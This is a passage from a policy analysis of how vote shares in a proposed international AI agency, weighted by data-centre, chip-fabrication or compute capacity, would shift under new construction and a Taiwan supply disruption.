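| Saudi Arabia | – | – | 3.5 GW | About 0% | 0.9% |
| South Korea | No major known site | – | 4 GW | About 0% | 1.1% |
| India | – | 1 GW | 5 GW | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| Europe | About 2 GW by the end of 2026 | – | Almost 21 GW | 0.5% | 5.6% |

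The UAE and Saudi Arabia would have at most about 2.3% of the votes, even if they built every gigawatt in the table. Those votes could still matter if the agency measured capacity by electrical power. China would then have about 15% on Europe 2031's forecast, so either Gulf state could supply the fraction of a point it needed to block a decision requiring 85% of the votes. If the agency measured computing power instead, all three countries together would have only about 9%, too little to block such a decision.

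The Netherlands' vote share remains small even in the high case. Europe 2031's database includes a planned Dutch site of more than 500 megawatts, which would earn about 0.1% of the votes.

Delays could change where companies build. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy modelled the costs, revenues and construction times of data centres in different countries. A one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its lifetime, more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled. It would also move the United States from first to fifth in their ranking, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. If war in the Middle East delayed Emirati projects by a year and a half, the UAE would fall to fourth.

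Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz would probably not derail the worldwide expansion, but could slow data-centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. The low case is therefore a better basis for the Gulf states' votes until their data centres are running.

### New chip factories

TSMC was operating one of its six planned Arizona factories in early 2026, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. If TSMC opened the other five, each of average size for a factory making logic chips below 20 nm, and nobody else expanded, the American share of capacity for those chips would rise from 24% to 31%, and Taiwan's would fall from 45% to 41%.

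One more American factory would raise the American share to 25.8% and give the United States a sole veto at a 75% voting threshold. A sole veto at a two-thirds threshold would take seven more factories. But other countries are expanding too, and *US on track for 22% of advanced node manufacturing by 2030* gives a lower American share, at which the United States would have a sole veto only at an 85% threshold.

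Japan's and Europe's plans are harder to convert into votes because the sizes and opening dates of new factories are uncertain. In a high case, Japan and Europe would each add two average factories and TSMC would complete its Arizona plan. Taiwan would then have 38% of the vote and the United States 29%, and Japan and Europe would each gain 3.5 percentage points from the new factories. In the low case, no new factories would open anywhere and the shares would not change.

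Taiwan keeps its veto at two-thirds in both cases. It would take seventeen new factories elsewhere, and none in Taiwan, to remove it.

It would take far fewer factories to change vote shares based on AI processor output. If Arizona made 30% of TSMC's AI processors, Taiwan would have 68% of the votes and the United States 29%. Taiwan could then still pass decisions alone if they required a two-thirds majority, but no longer if they required 75%.

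### An interruption of Taiwan's chip supply

In October 2026, Epoch AI published a model of a Taiwan supply shock. It estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. The model also covers decoupling, in which countries cut trade links with each other.

Epoch traces chips through input–output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry. This captures indirect dependence. Suppose a carmaker buys $3 of chips and $10 of electronic parts that contain another $4 of chips. It depends on $7 of chips, though its own accounts show only $3. The standard calculation for a whole economy is:

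x = (I − A)⁻¹ × y

Here y is what final customers buy from each industry, A is what each industry buys from the others per dollar of its own output, and I is the identity matrix. The result, x, is the total output each industry must produce. Analysts can then reduce the supply of Taiwanese chips in the model and see which industries depend on them.

Such tables normally assume that industries cannot switch to other inputs, which is reasonable for the first months of a crisis. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* describes an exercise in which US officials and companies found no good short-term responses to the disruption that would follow a Chinese attempt to unify with Taiwan. ITIF cites US International Trade Commission research showing that a major disruption could raise American logic chip prices by 59%.

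Bloomberg Economics modelled a much broader shock, a war between the United States and China over Taiwan. It estimated that the war would cost about $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6% of world output, according to Insurance Journal (2026). An agency's votes could shift quickly in such a crisis, though neither model predicts vote shares.

The effect on fabrication votes would depend on whether the treaty counted capacity or output. During a blockade, Taiwan's factories might be intact but unable to get materials or export chips. A formula based on installed capacity would leave Taiwan's votes unchanged, while one based on output would remove most of them at the next count. If fighting destroyed 39% of Taiwan's capacity to make logic chips below 20 nm, its share of the votes would fall just below one-third, and it could no longer block decisions that require a two-thirds majority. If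 fighting destroyed all of that capacity, the United States would have 44% of the votes, the same share as in an agency without Taiwan.

Vote shares based on the stock of compute would barely change at first, because existing data centres would keep running and companies would still be installing chips that had already left Taiwan. After that, new supply would nearly stop. Even processors made in Arizona would be affected, since nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan.

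China could gradually gain votes from Huawei's production. If Huawei kept adding 750,000 H100-equivalents a year to the mid-2026 stock while nobody else added any, China's share would rise from 10% to 11.5% after one year. It would pass 15% during the fourth year, which would let China block decisions that require 85% of the vote. The American share would still be above two-thirds. These figures assume that Huawei could keep getting memory and that no old chips were retired.

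A formula based on newly added compute would give a different result. Once chips from Taiwan ran out, China would have nearly all the votes because almost no other country would be adding capacity. China could suffer more economic damage than the United States and still gain control of the agency.

Averaging several years would slow these changes, but it might not preserve Taiwan's veto. If Taiwan had 45% of advanced-logic votes for two years and none in the third, its three-year average would be 30%, too little to block a decision alone if passing it required a two-thirds majority.
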